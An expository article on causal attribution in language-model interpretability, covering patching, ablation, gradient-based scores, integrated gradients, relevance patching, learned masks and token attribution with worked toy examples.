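# Attributing Language Model Behaviour to Tokens, Neurons and Weights

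## What tokens, neurons and weights are, and what it means to attribute an output to them

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Causal attribution is the attempt to work out which parts of the model or its input text produced a given output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what neural networks do by examining their internal parts. Suppose a model refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or only on the mention of some demographic group, and the output looks the same either way. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) give this example in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, and point out that a refusal based on toxicity is much more likely to carry over safely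 to new requests.

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to decide which parts to attribute an output to. These can be the words of the prompt, units inside the network, or the individual numbers set during training. Following one prompt through a model shows how they differ.

### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that passes text through a stack of similar layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that much attribution work has since adopted, and this section follows that description.

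A model should continue the prompt "The parents" with a plural verb such as "are". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs this prompt with "The parent", which should be followed by "is". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "The parents" becomes "The" and "parents". It then looks up a vector for each token. In Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open model, that vector is a list of 2,560 numbers.

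Each token position keeps a vector of this length all the way through the network. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that what stands at a position after layer $i$ is a running sum:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). This running sum is called the residual stream, and it does no processing of its own. Anything added to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 3 can directly affect an MLP in layer 30.

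Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head has four weight matrices, which Elhage and colleagues sort by job. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how strongly position $i$ draws on each earlier position $j$ and on itself, a set of proportions $A_{ij}$. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies across. The output of the head at position $i$ is

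$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up, which is why it makes sense to score them one by one.

In "The parents", the heads have little information to move, because the noun is already at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. A harder item from the same test set is "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". The subject is four words back, with a misleading plural, "managers", in between. Attention is the only route between positions, so at least one head has to move the information that "athlete" is singular towards the last position.

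The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies that by an output matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. A neuron is one of the hidden units between the two matrices, and its activation is its value after the nonlinear function. For example, a neuron might be active on plural nouns and have an output that favours "are" over "is". Mueller and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any single coordinate of an activation vector.

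After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" gives a single number for how much more likely the model makes the plural verb than the singular. Attribution needs a number like this to measure changes in the model's output.

The weights, or parameters, are the entries in all these matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards the model uses the same values on every prompt.

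### What would have happened otherwise

To attribute an output to a part is to ask what the output would have been had that part been different. The philosopher David Lewis analysed causation along these lines in 1973: an event depends causally on another if it would have happened with it and would not have happened without it. Mueller and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement. Let $m$ be the chosen output number, $x$ the prompt, and $v$ the value that some internal part takes when the model runs normally. The researcher steps in and sets the part to another value $v'$. The part's indirect effect is the difference this makes:

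$$IE = m(x) - m(x \mid do(v \rightarrow v'))$$

In an invented example, a model's preference for "are" over "is" is 4.0 on "The parents" and −3.0 on "The parent", so changing the prompt changes the preference by 7.0. If we run the model on "The parents" again, but give one neuron the activation it had on "The parent", and the preference falls to 3.4, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.6, about 9% of the total change.

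That procedure, called patching, replaces a part's value with the value it has in another run. Ablation removes the part's effect by setting its value to zero or to its average over many inputs. The two methods can give different results. For example, a neuron that favours all verbs equally, singular or plural, has the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, but ablating it might leave the model unable to produce a verb. Patching with a well-matched prompt finds only the parts that respond to one contrast, while ablation finds far more, including parts of little interest. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it may well spoil verb agreement in a sentence about a dog, but we would learn almost nothing from that about how the model handles agreement in general. They also regard zero as an unprincipled replacement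 value, because a neuron's usual activation may not be zero and the rest of the network may never have received a zero from it in training.

The counterfactual test can also miss components that matter. When an experimenter disables one attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes and the disabled head scores near zero even though it affected the output in the normal run.

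The same question applies to tokens and weights. An experimenter can delete the token "parents" or swap it for another word, and can replace a weight with zero or with its value in an earlier version of the model. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used earlier values in an instruction-trained model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found that restoring 1% of the model's weights was enough to remove its refusals.

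Scoring parts individually is rarely enough, because parts work together. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation that a researcher considers responsible for a behaviour. Its nodes are the chosen units, and its edges represent the influence of one unit on another. The behaviour should persist when everything outside the circuit is ablated and disappear when the circuit itself is ablated.

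Attributing an output to tokens, neurons or weights differs from asking which training examples caused a behaviour. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare attribution to the input, to training data and to model components. The simplest way to attribute an output to training data is to delete one example, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the new model with the old one. This shows how the model would have differed had it been trained without that example. Attribution to tokens, neurons or weights takes the trained model as given. It may show which weights make "are" follow "parents" without showing which of the many plural sentences in the training text gave those weights their values. Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods are more alike than their separate literatures suggest,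 since all of them rely on perturbing something, taking gradients or fitting a linear approximation. This is a fair point about technique, but the methods still answer different questions.

### One case or every case

Tokens belong to a single input. A finding that "parents" decided the verb predicted after "The parents" applies only to that prompt, and a prompt about dogs needs a new analysis. A neuron exists in every run, but its activation varies with the input and the token position, so Arora, Wu and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two separate nodes of a circuit. A trained model's weights are the same for every input and position.

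Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 at "parents" and 0 at "The", and a weight of 0.5 connects it to one coordinate of the residual stream. The neuron then adds 1.0 to that coordinate at "parents" and nothing at "The". The contribution changes with the activation, while the weight stays at 0.5. A weight's score on a particular prompt is therefore specific to that prompt, just as a token's score is. But because the weight is the same for all inputs, it may also be possible to give a single description of what the connection does across all of them.

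*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the contents of the program's memory while it runs. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to examine them all. Programmers face the same problem when they take apart an unfamiliar program, and they get round it by reading the code, which is finite. The hope is that researchers can do the same by studying a network's weights. Methods that examine a network's behaviour around one input at a time can't avoid the problem this way.

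But the analogy also shows the main difficulty in interpreting weights. An instruction like y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, and Olah concludes that nobody can understand it without first understanding both activations. Interpreting weights therefore requires making sense of neurons, or of some other division of the activations.

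Then there is the matter of numbers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with 2.6 to 4.0 billion parameters. Counting each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one component, the models have between 234 and 1,188 components. They have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Qwen3-4B is the largest of the five:

| Unit | How many in Qwen3-4B | What varies between inputs |
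|---|---|---|
| Input token | As many as the prompt has | The token itself |
| Component (head or MLP layer) | 1,188 | Its output vector, at every position |
| Neuron | 350,208 | Its activation, at every position |
| Weight | About 4.0 billion | Nothing |

Each neuron in this model has 2,560 incoming weights in each of its MLP layer's two input matrices and 2,560 outgoing weights, for a total of 7,680. Across all neurons, this comes to about 2.7 billion weights, two-thirds of the model. Treating a neuron as one unit means treating its 7,680 weights as a block.

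Finer units take more computation to test. Intervening on each part separately requires one run of the model per part, which is easy for 1,188 components, slow for 350,208 neurons and infeasible for four billion weights. Because parts interact, a complete account would require testing every combination of them, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ parts, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues note. Researchers use gradient estimates and learned masks largely to avoid so many runs. Very small units may also have effects too small to detect. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how ablating single neurons changed a model's predictions of its own reasoning text, and the median effect was about a quarter of the smallest change the set-up could reliably detect.

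### What makes a good unit

Mueller and colleagues call any unit that carries influence from input to output a mediator, and propose four criteria for judging one. A *sparse* explanation uses as little of the network as possible, and a *general* one covers the widest range of data. A *selective* explanation accounts for the behaviour of interest and as little else as possible, and a *faithful* one reflects what the original model does. Because these criteria conflict, Mueller and colleagues look for the best available trade-off, excluding the trivial solution of naming the whole network as the cause of everything.

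The importance of each criterion depends on the purpose. Explaining a behaviour requires all four, as well as units that a person can understand. Testing an existing hypothesis about the mechanism requires interventions to change the output as predicted, but the units needn't be intelligible because the hypothesis supplies their meaning. For locating and editing a behaviour, the main test is how well the edited model performs, and understanding matters even less. Sparsity and generality still matter, because retraining every weight might produce the desired change very effectively but with unwanted side effects.

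No unit is best by all of these standards. Whole layers are few and quick to search, but each carries so much information that finding a behaviour there explains little. Attention heads are still easy to enumerate and show how information travels between words, though a single head usually does several jobs. Neurons are finer units, and an exhaustive search is still possible in principle, but many respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron can be sparse without being selective. The survey favours starting an explanation from directions in activation space, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder learns, but warns that a unit obtained by training a second model may misrepresent the first. Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute this low ranking of neurons because they found neuron circuits as sparse as feature circuits.

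Selectivity has been tested directly less than the other three criteria. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume it follows from faithfulness and sparsity, and say that this needs checking. Li and Subramani check it by testing whether removing a task's circuit harms performance on that task more than on others, a property they call specificity. They also measure consistency, the extent to which the same units recur across examples of one task.

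The survey does not include individual weights among its mediators, and it describes the neuron as the smallest meaningful unit in the computation. Leaving weights out makes sense because a mediator is a value that arises between input and output, while a weight is in place before any input arrives. Yet the survey's history of the field begins with weights. Networks were once small enough to inspect by hand, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, presenting the training method that neural networks still use, inspected every activation and weight in theirs to see what rules it had learned.

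## How to score a part's effect

A network small enough to work through by hand is still the easiest place to see how scoring works. Researchers use three families of methods. They can change a part and run the model again, estimate the effect of such a change from gradients, or train a mask that separates the parts a behaviour needs from those it can do without. The methods can disagree even about this network, which has two inputs, two neurons and one output:

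$$h_1 = \text{relu}(3x_1 - 4x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 + h_2$$

The function relu returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the neurons have activations $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$, and the output is $y = 7$.

### Changing a part and running the model again

Direct intervention measures a part's indirect effect by changing the part, here by setting it to zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises $h_1$ to 6, lowers $h_2$ to 2 and doubles the output from 7 to 14. The effect of $x_2$ is therefore 7 − 14 = −7, which means $x_2$ was lowering the output. Setting $x_1$ to zero instead gives $h_1 = \text{relu}(-4) = 0$, $h_2 = 1$ and $y = 1$, so the effect of $x_1$ is 7 − 1 = 6.

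These effects are exact, but they do not divide the output between the inputs. They add up to −1, although removing both inputs lowers $y$ by 7, to zero. The totals differ because the inputs interact. Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 14 when $x_2$ is absent but by only 6 when it is present.

The starting point matters in language models too. An experimenter can patch a part's value from the counterpart run into the normal run, or the reverse. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tried both on a benchmark of language tasks. Restoring normal values one at a time in the counterpart run ranked the parts about as well as a random order, while patching counterpart values into the normal run worked much better. We would expect this if a behaviour needs several parts at once, since restoring only one of them will not bring it back.

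One way to handle interactions is to add the parts in every possible order and average each part's contributions, which gives its Shapley value. In the example, $x_1$ contributes 14 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 10. $x_2$ contributes 1 or −7, for an average of −3. The two averages add up to 7, the effect of adding both parts. But this method requires running the network on all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ parts, which means four runs here and more than a million for 20 parts. Sampling a few orders can reduce the number of runs, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) also warn in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that some combinations may be so unlike the training data that the network's output is misleading.

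Even with one forward pass (a run from input to output) per part and prompt, the total is large. Arora, Acharya and colleagues needed between 63,000 and 144,000 passes per task for attention heads and whole MLP layers.

### Estimating every effect at once

The gradient of the output with respect to a part is the rate at which the output changes when that part changes slightly. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all parts together. Multiplying a part's gradient by the size of the intended change gives an estimate of its indirect effect:

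$$IE \approx (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

As before, $m$ is the output number, $v$ is the part's normal value and $v'$ is the replacement. This is the input-times-gradient score, which interpretability researchers usually call attribution patching when $v'$ comes from a second prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough to score every part on a pair of prompts.

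We can apply the formula to the four first-layer weights of the small network, again with zero as the replacement. The weight 3 connects $x_1$ to $h_1$. Raising it slightly raises $h_1$ by $x_1 = 2$ times as much, and $y$ by twice that, so the gradient is 4 and the score is 3 × 4 = 12. The other weights work the same way:

| | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ | Sum (neuron score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into $h_1$ | 12 | −8 | 4 |
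| Into $h_2$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum (input score) | 14 | −7 | 7 |

Each row sum equals the score we get by applying the formula directly to that neuron. For instance, $h_1$ has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 2, so its score is 4. Each column sum likewise equals the score of that input. The coarser scores are therefore sums of the finer ones, and they hide cancellation. The score of 4 makes $h_1$ look only slightly more important than $h_2$, but it is the sum of two contributions, 12 and −8.

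How good are these scores as predictions? Removing each part in turn gives the answer:

| Part removed | Predicted fall in $y$ | Actual fall in $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x_1$ | 14 | 6 |
| Input $x_2$ | −7 | −7 |
| Neuron $h_1$ | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron $h_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| Weight 3, from $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 12 | 4 |
| Weight −4, from $x_2$ to $h_1$ | −8 | −8 |
| Weight 1, from $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Weight 1, from $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 1 | 1 |

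Six of the eight predictions are exact. The other two are far too large because $h_1$ switches off partway through the change. As $x_1$ falls from 2, the output at first falls at the predicted rate of 7 per unit. At $x_1 = 4/3$, $h_1$ reaches zero, and from there the output falls only through $h_2$, at a rate of 1 per unit. Removing the weight 3 also switches $h_1$ off. The neuron contributed only 4 to the output, so the output falls by 4 rather than the predicted 12. The gradient measures only the slope at the starting point, so it doesn't account for the change in slope when $h_1$ reaches zero.

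The sums in the first table also depend on certain conditions. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved that the scores of the parameters entering a neuron add up to the scores of those leaving it if the activation function is relu or something similar. Parameters here include biases, the constants that many networks add before applying the activation function. If we add a bias of 1 to $h_1$, then $h_1$ becomes 3 and $y$ becomes 9, but the inputs still score 14 and −7, which add up to 7, and the other 2 comes from the bias. If there are no biases and the baseline (the reference value for every part) is zero, the scores of each layer add up to the whole output.

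With another baseline, the sum of the scores can also differ from the change in output. If we compare the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 1), only $x_1$ changes and its score is 14, but the output changes by 6.

When weights are ranked across a whole network, those in larger layers tend to rank lower, because every layer's scores have the same total and a layer with more weights has a lower average. The first layer of the small network has four weights that average 1.75, while the output layer's two weights score 4 and 3 and average 3.5. Tanaka and colleagues found that deleting the lowest-scoring weights all at once tends to strip the largest layer, and can remove it entirely, which disconnects the network's input from its output.

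### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient taken at a single point can also miss an effect altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \text{relu}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ scores zero even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

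$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is therefore a half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

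For the small network, integrated gradients from a zero baseline still gives 14 and −7. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that it always equals input times gradient in bias-free relu networks. Scaling both inputs down together scales every activation by the same factor, so no neuron switches off before the inputs reach zero, and the gradient stays constant. The gradient does change if we hold $x_2$ at 1 and move only $x_1$ from 0 to 2. It is 1 for the first two-thirds of the way and 7 for the rest, which averages to 3 and gives a score of 6, the true effect of removing $x_1$. A complete set of scores can therefore be wrong about every individual removal, because completeness concerns the effect of changing all the inputs together.

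Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the output of 7 completely, but one gives 14 and −7 while the other gives 10 and −3. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between such answers somewhat subjective. They proved that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Such uniqueness results are a limited reason to prefer a method because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes in its survey of them, each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

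In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient calculations, though studies of language models often use fewer. Ten evenly spaced points on the path for $x_1$ alone give 6.8 instead of 6, because four of them fall on the steep part.

A neuron's activation may not follow a straight line even when the input does. The correct method, called conductance, therefore multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation over that step and adds up the results. Many studies instead multiply the average gradient by the total change in activation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues call this shortcut mathematically incorrect but found that the two methods agreed closely in practice.

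The amount of computation depends on the path. Moving the whole input at once takes one backward pass per point on the path and scores every part together. Using a separate path for each part predicts the effect of removing that part much better, but multiplies the number of backward passes by the number of parts. For the attention heads of a model with 8 billion parameters, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the computing time for separate paths at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

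### Correcting the gradient

Because single-gradient scores take so little compute, several groups have tried to make them more accurate. Zhang and Wang first measured the scores' error. For each model and task, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching had errors of 7% to 69%. One GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its gradient score, which was 4.4 times too small.

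They traced most of the error to curvature, the extent to which the gradient itself changes during the patch. If $\delta = v' - v$ is the change in the part's value, the main term that the gradient score leaves out is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the part. What matters is the curvature of everything downstream. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the patched unit's own activation function, but this was almost unrelated to the curvature of the full network, and correcting with it made the estimates worse than before. Computing the full term takes one additional backward pass.

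The correction helps more in some cases than in others. On one task with Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the error from 20% to 8%, and dividing the patch into five smaller steps brought the error down to 4%. On a test of factual recall in the same model, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. In the smaller Pythia-410M, a single-step correction overshot and doubled the error on one task, but taking more steps fixed this. The correction would not change the mistaken value of 14 in the small relu network, because the curvature is zero on either side of the kink.

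Relevance patching (RelP) instead changes the rules for computing the gradient. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapts these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's score back through the network while trying to preserve its total. In a plain ReLU network, the basic form of the older method reduces to input times gradient. In a transformer, other operations prevent the scores from adding up to the output's score, even without biases.

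The SiLU activation function, for example, multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. An input of 2 gives an output of 1.76, but input times gradient gives 2.18, because increasing $z$ also increases the factor. RelP treats the factor as a constant and gets 1.76. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the vector barely changes the result, and the input-times-gradient scores add up to roughly zero. RelP treats the divisor as a constant too. Where a layer multiplies two activations together, input times gradient gives each the full product as its score, so RelP gives each half.

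These rules leave the forward pass alone. They change only the gradient, so the formula becomes

$$\text{RelP} = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{rep}}}{\partial v}$$

where $m_{\text{rep}}$ is the same output number calculated through a replacement model with the modified backward rules. The cost is still one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts of the form "Then Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a book to", where the model should say "John". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects, and RelP had one of 0.956.

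The rules can also discard real effects. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it credits a part for influencing what a head copies but not where the head attends. This may explain its mixed results. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that it selected better neurons for verb agreement than integrated gradients did, with one backward pass instead of ten. Arora, Acharya and colleagues, however, found it worse at ranking attention heads and MLP layers on other tasks.

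A hybrid method, described by Zhang, Zheng and Wang in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), starts with gradient scores and checks a few of them. In a small test on GPT-2, they found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. They also found that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They therefore patch a representative sample of parts exactly and add the median error to the estimates for the unmeasured parts. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the highest-scoring neurons exactly.

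The gain is larger when effects are averaged over many prompts, because the estimate for a given component tends to err in the same direction each time. On factual recall, Zhang, Zheng and Wang learned corrections from a few prompts and applied them to new prompts without making any exact measurements on those. This cut the error in the components' estimated average effects by 75–79%.

### Learning which parts to keep

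All these corrections try to predict what happens when one part changes, but the parts with the highest individual scores may not form a working circuit. Mask learning searches for the circuit directly. It assigns each part $i$ a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and runs the model with a mixture of two values:

$$\tilde{v}_i = \alpha_i v_i + (1 - \alpha_i)\,v'_i$$

Here $v'_i$ is the part's value on a counterpart prompt, and $v_i$ is what the part computes from its own inputs, which the mask may already have altered. At $\alpha_i = 1$ the part works normally, and at $\alpha_i = 0$ it takes the value $v'_i$. Gradient descent adjusts the mask, but not the model's weights, to preserve the behaviour with as few working parts as possible.

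Older methods usually do this by minimising

$$\text{loss on the task} + \lambda \times \text{a measure of how many parts remain}$$

The result depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$, which a researcher has to find by trial and error. Each run also produces a mask of roughly one size, so covering a range of sizes requires many runs. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues did this with two older methods, it took about 50 times as much computation as their own method, Matryoshka Attribution.

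Matryoshka Attribution has no penalty. It gives every one of the $N$ parts a score $s_i$, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $N - 1$, along with a pair of prompts.
2. Turn the scores into a mask, $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and the shift $c_k$ makes the mask values add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with this mask and measure how well it preserves the behaviour.
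4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the scores, and update them.

For example, suppose four parts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With a budget of 1, the mask values are about 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. With a budget of 3, they are 0.95, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.47. Raising the budget raises every value but never changes their order. If we keep only the top $k$ parts, each circuit therefore contains all the smaller ones, and a single training run gives nested circuits of every size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues used 500 steps for attention heads and MLP layers, and 5,000 for neurons, with one backward pass per step.

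The method has an exact connection to the gradient scores. Let $g_i$ be the input-times-gradient score of part $i$ for the loss, calculated in the masked run. Arora, Acharya and colleagues show that the gradient used to update the part's Matryoshka score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1 - \alpha_i)\,(g_i - \bar{g})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\bar{g}$ is a weighted average of $g$ over all the parts. So each update is an input-times-gradient score with the average subtracted. The factor $\alpha_i(1 - \alpha_i)$ is largest at $\alpha_i = 0.5$, which concentrates learning on the parts closest to the boundary between keeping and removing.

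Averaged over $k$, the first step of ordinary gradient descent is proportional to integrated gradients with the mean subtracted, apart from an error that shrinks as $N$ grows. This is because all the scores start at zero, so every part has the same mask value, $t = k/N$, and drawing $k$ at random picks a random point on the straight line between a fully replaced model ($t = 0$) and the normal one ($t = 1$). The factor above weights points on this line by $6t(1 - t)$, which favours the middle, but a suitable distribution of budgets would weight them equally. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the mask values are no longer equal and each part's gradient depends on which other parts the mask keeps.

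Subtracting the mean keeps the scores in the same order, but they no longer add up to the output. In the small network, it would turn input scores of 14 and −7 into 10.5 and −10.5. Adding any constant to all the Matryoshka scores leaves every mask unchanged, so only the differences between scores have meaning. A user can tell which parts to keep first, but not what share of the output a part supplied. A well-known impossibility theorem about attribution scores that add up therefore does not apply to this method.

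The quality of a learned mask depends on its loss, and a loss that rewards a large output can be misleading. If we could keep only one input of the small network and wanted $y$ to be as high as possible, we would keep $x_1$ and get 14, double the network's actual output of 7. That mask would be a poor description of how the network computes its output, even though it minimises the loss.

Training details also affect the rankings. The Adam optimiser rescales each update by the size of recent gradients, which under its default settings discards most of the information about how large an effect is. This made the rankings of neurons worse until Arora, Acharya and colleagues changed one setting. Versions that used all-or-nothing masks during training produced nonsensical rankings for one task in one model. Repeated runs of the final method usually gave similar results, but benchmark scores on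 one set of science questions varied considerably with the random seed.

### One weight at many positions

The small network uses each weight once. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, and this changes what a weight's score means. Suppose a matrix $W$ multiplies the vector $x_p$ at each position $p$ to give $z_p = Wx_p$. For a single position, the gradient of the output with respect to $W$ is the outer product of the gradient at $z_p$ and the input $x_p$, a standard result that *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) sets out. The full gradient adds up one such term for each position, so the score of the weight from input coordinate $j$ to unit $i$ is

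$$\text{score}(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\sum_p \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_{p,i}}\,x_{p,j}$$

A weight's score is the sum of its contributions at every position. In the prompt "The parents", a weight that contributes 12 at "parents" and nothing at "The" gets the same score as one that contributes 6 at each, so the score doesn't show which token mattered. A weight that contributes 12 at one position and −12 at the other scores zero, even though the model relied on it at both. Positions are also summed when the baseline is an earlier version of the model. For example, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight's change during training by its gradient, which covers all positions together, to screen neurons that are too numerous to test exactly.

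Direct intervention on a weight has the same limitation, since replacing the weight changes the computation at every position at once. Neurons avoid it because we can score the same neuron separately at each position. We could do the same for weights by keeping the terms of the sum separate, but we would have to store one score per weight for every position in the prompt. Even then, the scores would not fully isolate the effect of each token, because by the later layers attention has mixed information from "The" into the vector at "parents". A high score at "parents" therefore does not prove that the word itself was responsible.

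## Attributing an output to input tokens

A token's influence is easier to check than a weight's, because anyone can change a word in the prompt and run the model again. Tokens are also the only units in a language model that a reader already understands. To attribute an output to tokens, a researcher chooses an output to explain, decides what to replace each token with, scores the tokens, and tests the scores by deleting or restoring text.

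### Choosing the output and the replacement

Take the earlier prompt "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". Comparing "does" with "do" ensures that a word gets no credit for making every verb more likely. In an invented example, suppose that a model choosing between these two verbs gives "does" a probability of 0.90. Changing one word at a time might then give these results:

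| Change to the prompt | Probability of "does" | Score of the changed word |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "athlete" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Replace "athlete" with "athletes" | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Replace "athlete" with "runner" | 0.90 | 0 |
| Remove "managers" | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Remove "like" | 0.90 | 0 |

"Athlete" gets three different scores, all correct. Replacing it with "athletes" shows that the model uses the noun's number, while replacing it with "runner" suggests that the model uses little else about the noun. Removing "athlete" leaves a broken sentence in which "managers" is the only noun. The negative score for "managers" means that it made the model more likely to choose the wrong verb.

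Choosing replacements by hand is practical only for short prompts. Automated methods usually insert a vector of zeros, a special token such as the one that marks the end of a text, or a plausible word from another language model. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over every word that could have stood in that position. Their score for the token at position $\mu$ is

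$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(w \mid \text{rest of } p)\; P(r \mid p_{\mu \to w})}$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $r$ is the response, and $p_{\mu \to w}$ is the prompt with the word $w$ at position $\mu$. Suppose "athlete" and "athletes" were the only possibilities and equally likely. The denominator would be the average of 0.90 and 0.05, which is 0.475, and the score would be log(0.90/0.475) = 0.64. A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take account of the words after it too.

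None of these scores requires access to the network's internals, which gradient methods need. The averaging method does, however, need the model's output probabilities, which Shilpika and colleagues say are easy to get from a model running locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

Token scores identify the evidence a model used, but not the computation it performed on that evidence. If a model correctly answers "What is 48 + 27?", changing any digit should change the answer, whether the model adds the numbers or has memorised the sum. Similarly, a high score for "athlete" does not explain how the model carries the information that the subject is singular past "managers" to the end of the prompt.

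### Testing a ranking by deletion

If a ranking is good, removing its top words should damage the output quickly. The deletion test removes words one after another, starting with the highest-scoring word, and tracks the probability of the original output. For the three content words in the example, two possible rankings might give:

| Order of removal | None removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
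|---|---|---|---|---|
| "athlete", "like", "managers" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "managers", "like", "athlete" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Removing "athlete" first gives an area under the curve of 0.37, and removing it last gives 0.87. A lower area is better. In the top row, the probability rises back to 0.50 at the end because removing "managers" takes away the misleading plural. The insertion test instead starts with all three words missing and restores them from the top of the ranking, so a higher area is better. Restoring "athlete" first gives an area of 0.87.

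### Two recent scoring methods

To catch words whose effect a single gradient would miss, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities for each token $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at the prediction's position, weighted by the size of the vectors the heads copy. $S_i$ is the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. $I_i$ measures how far the model's output distribution shifts when the token is masked. Because $M_i$ multiplies the other terms, a token with no attention path to the prediction scores zero.

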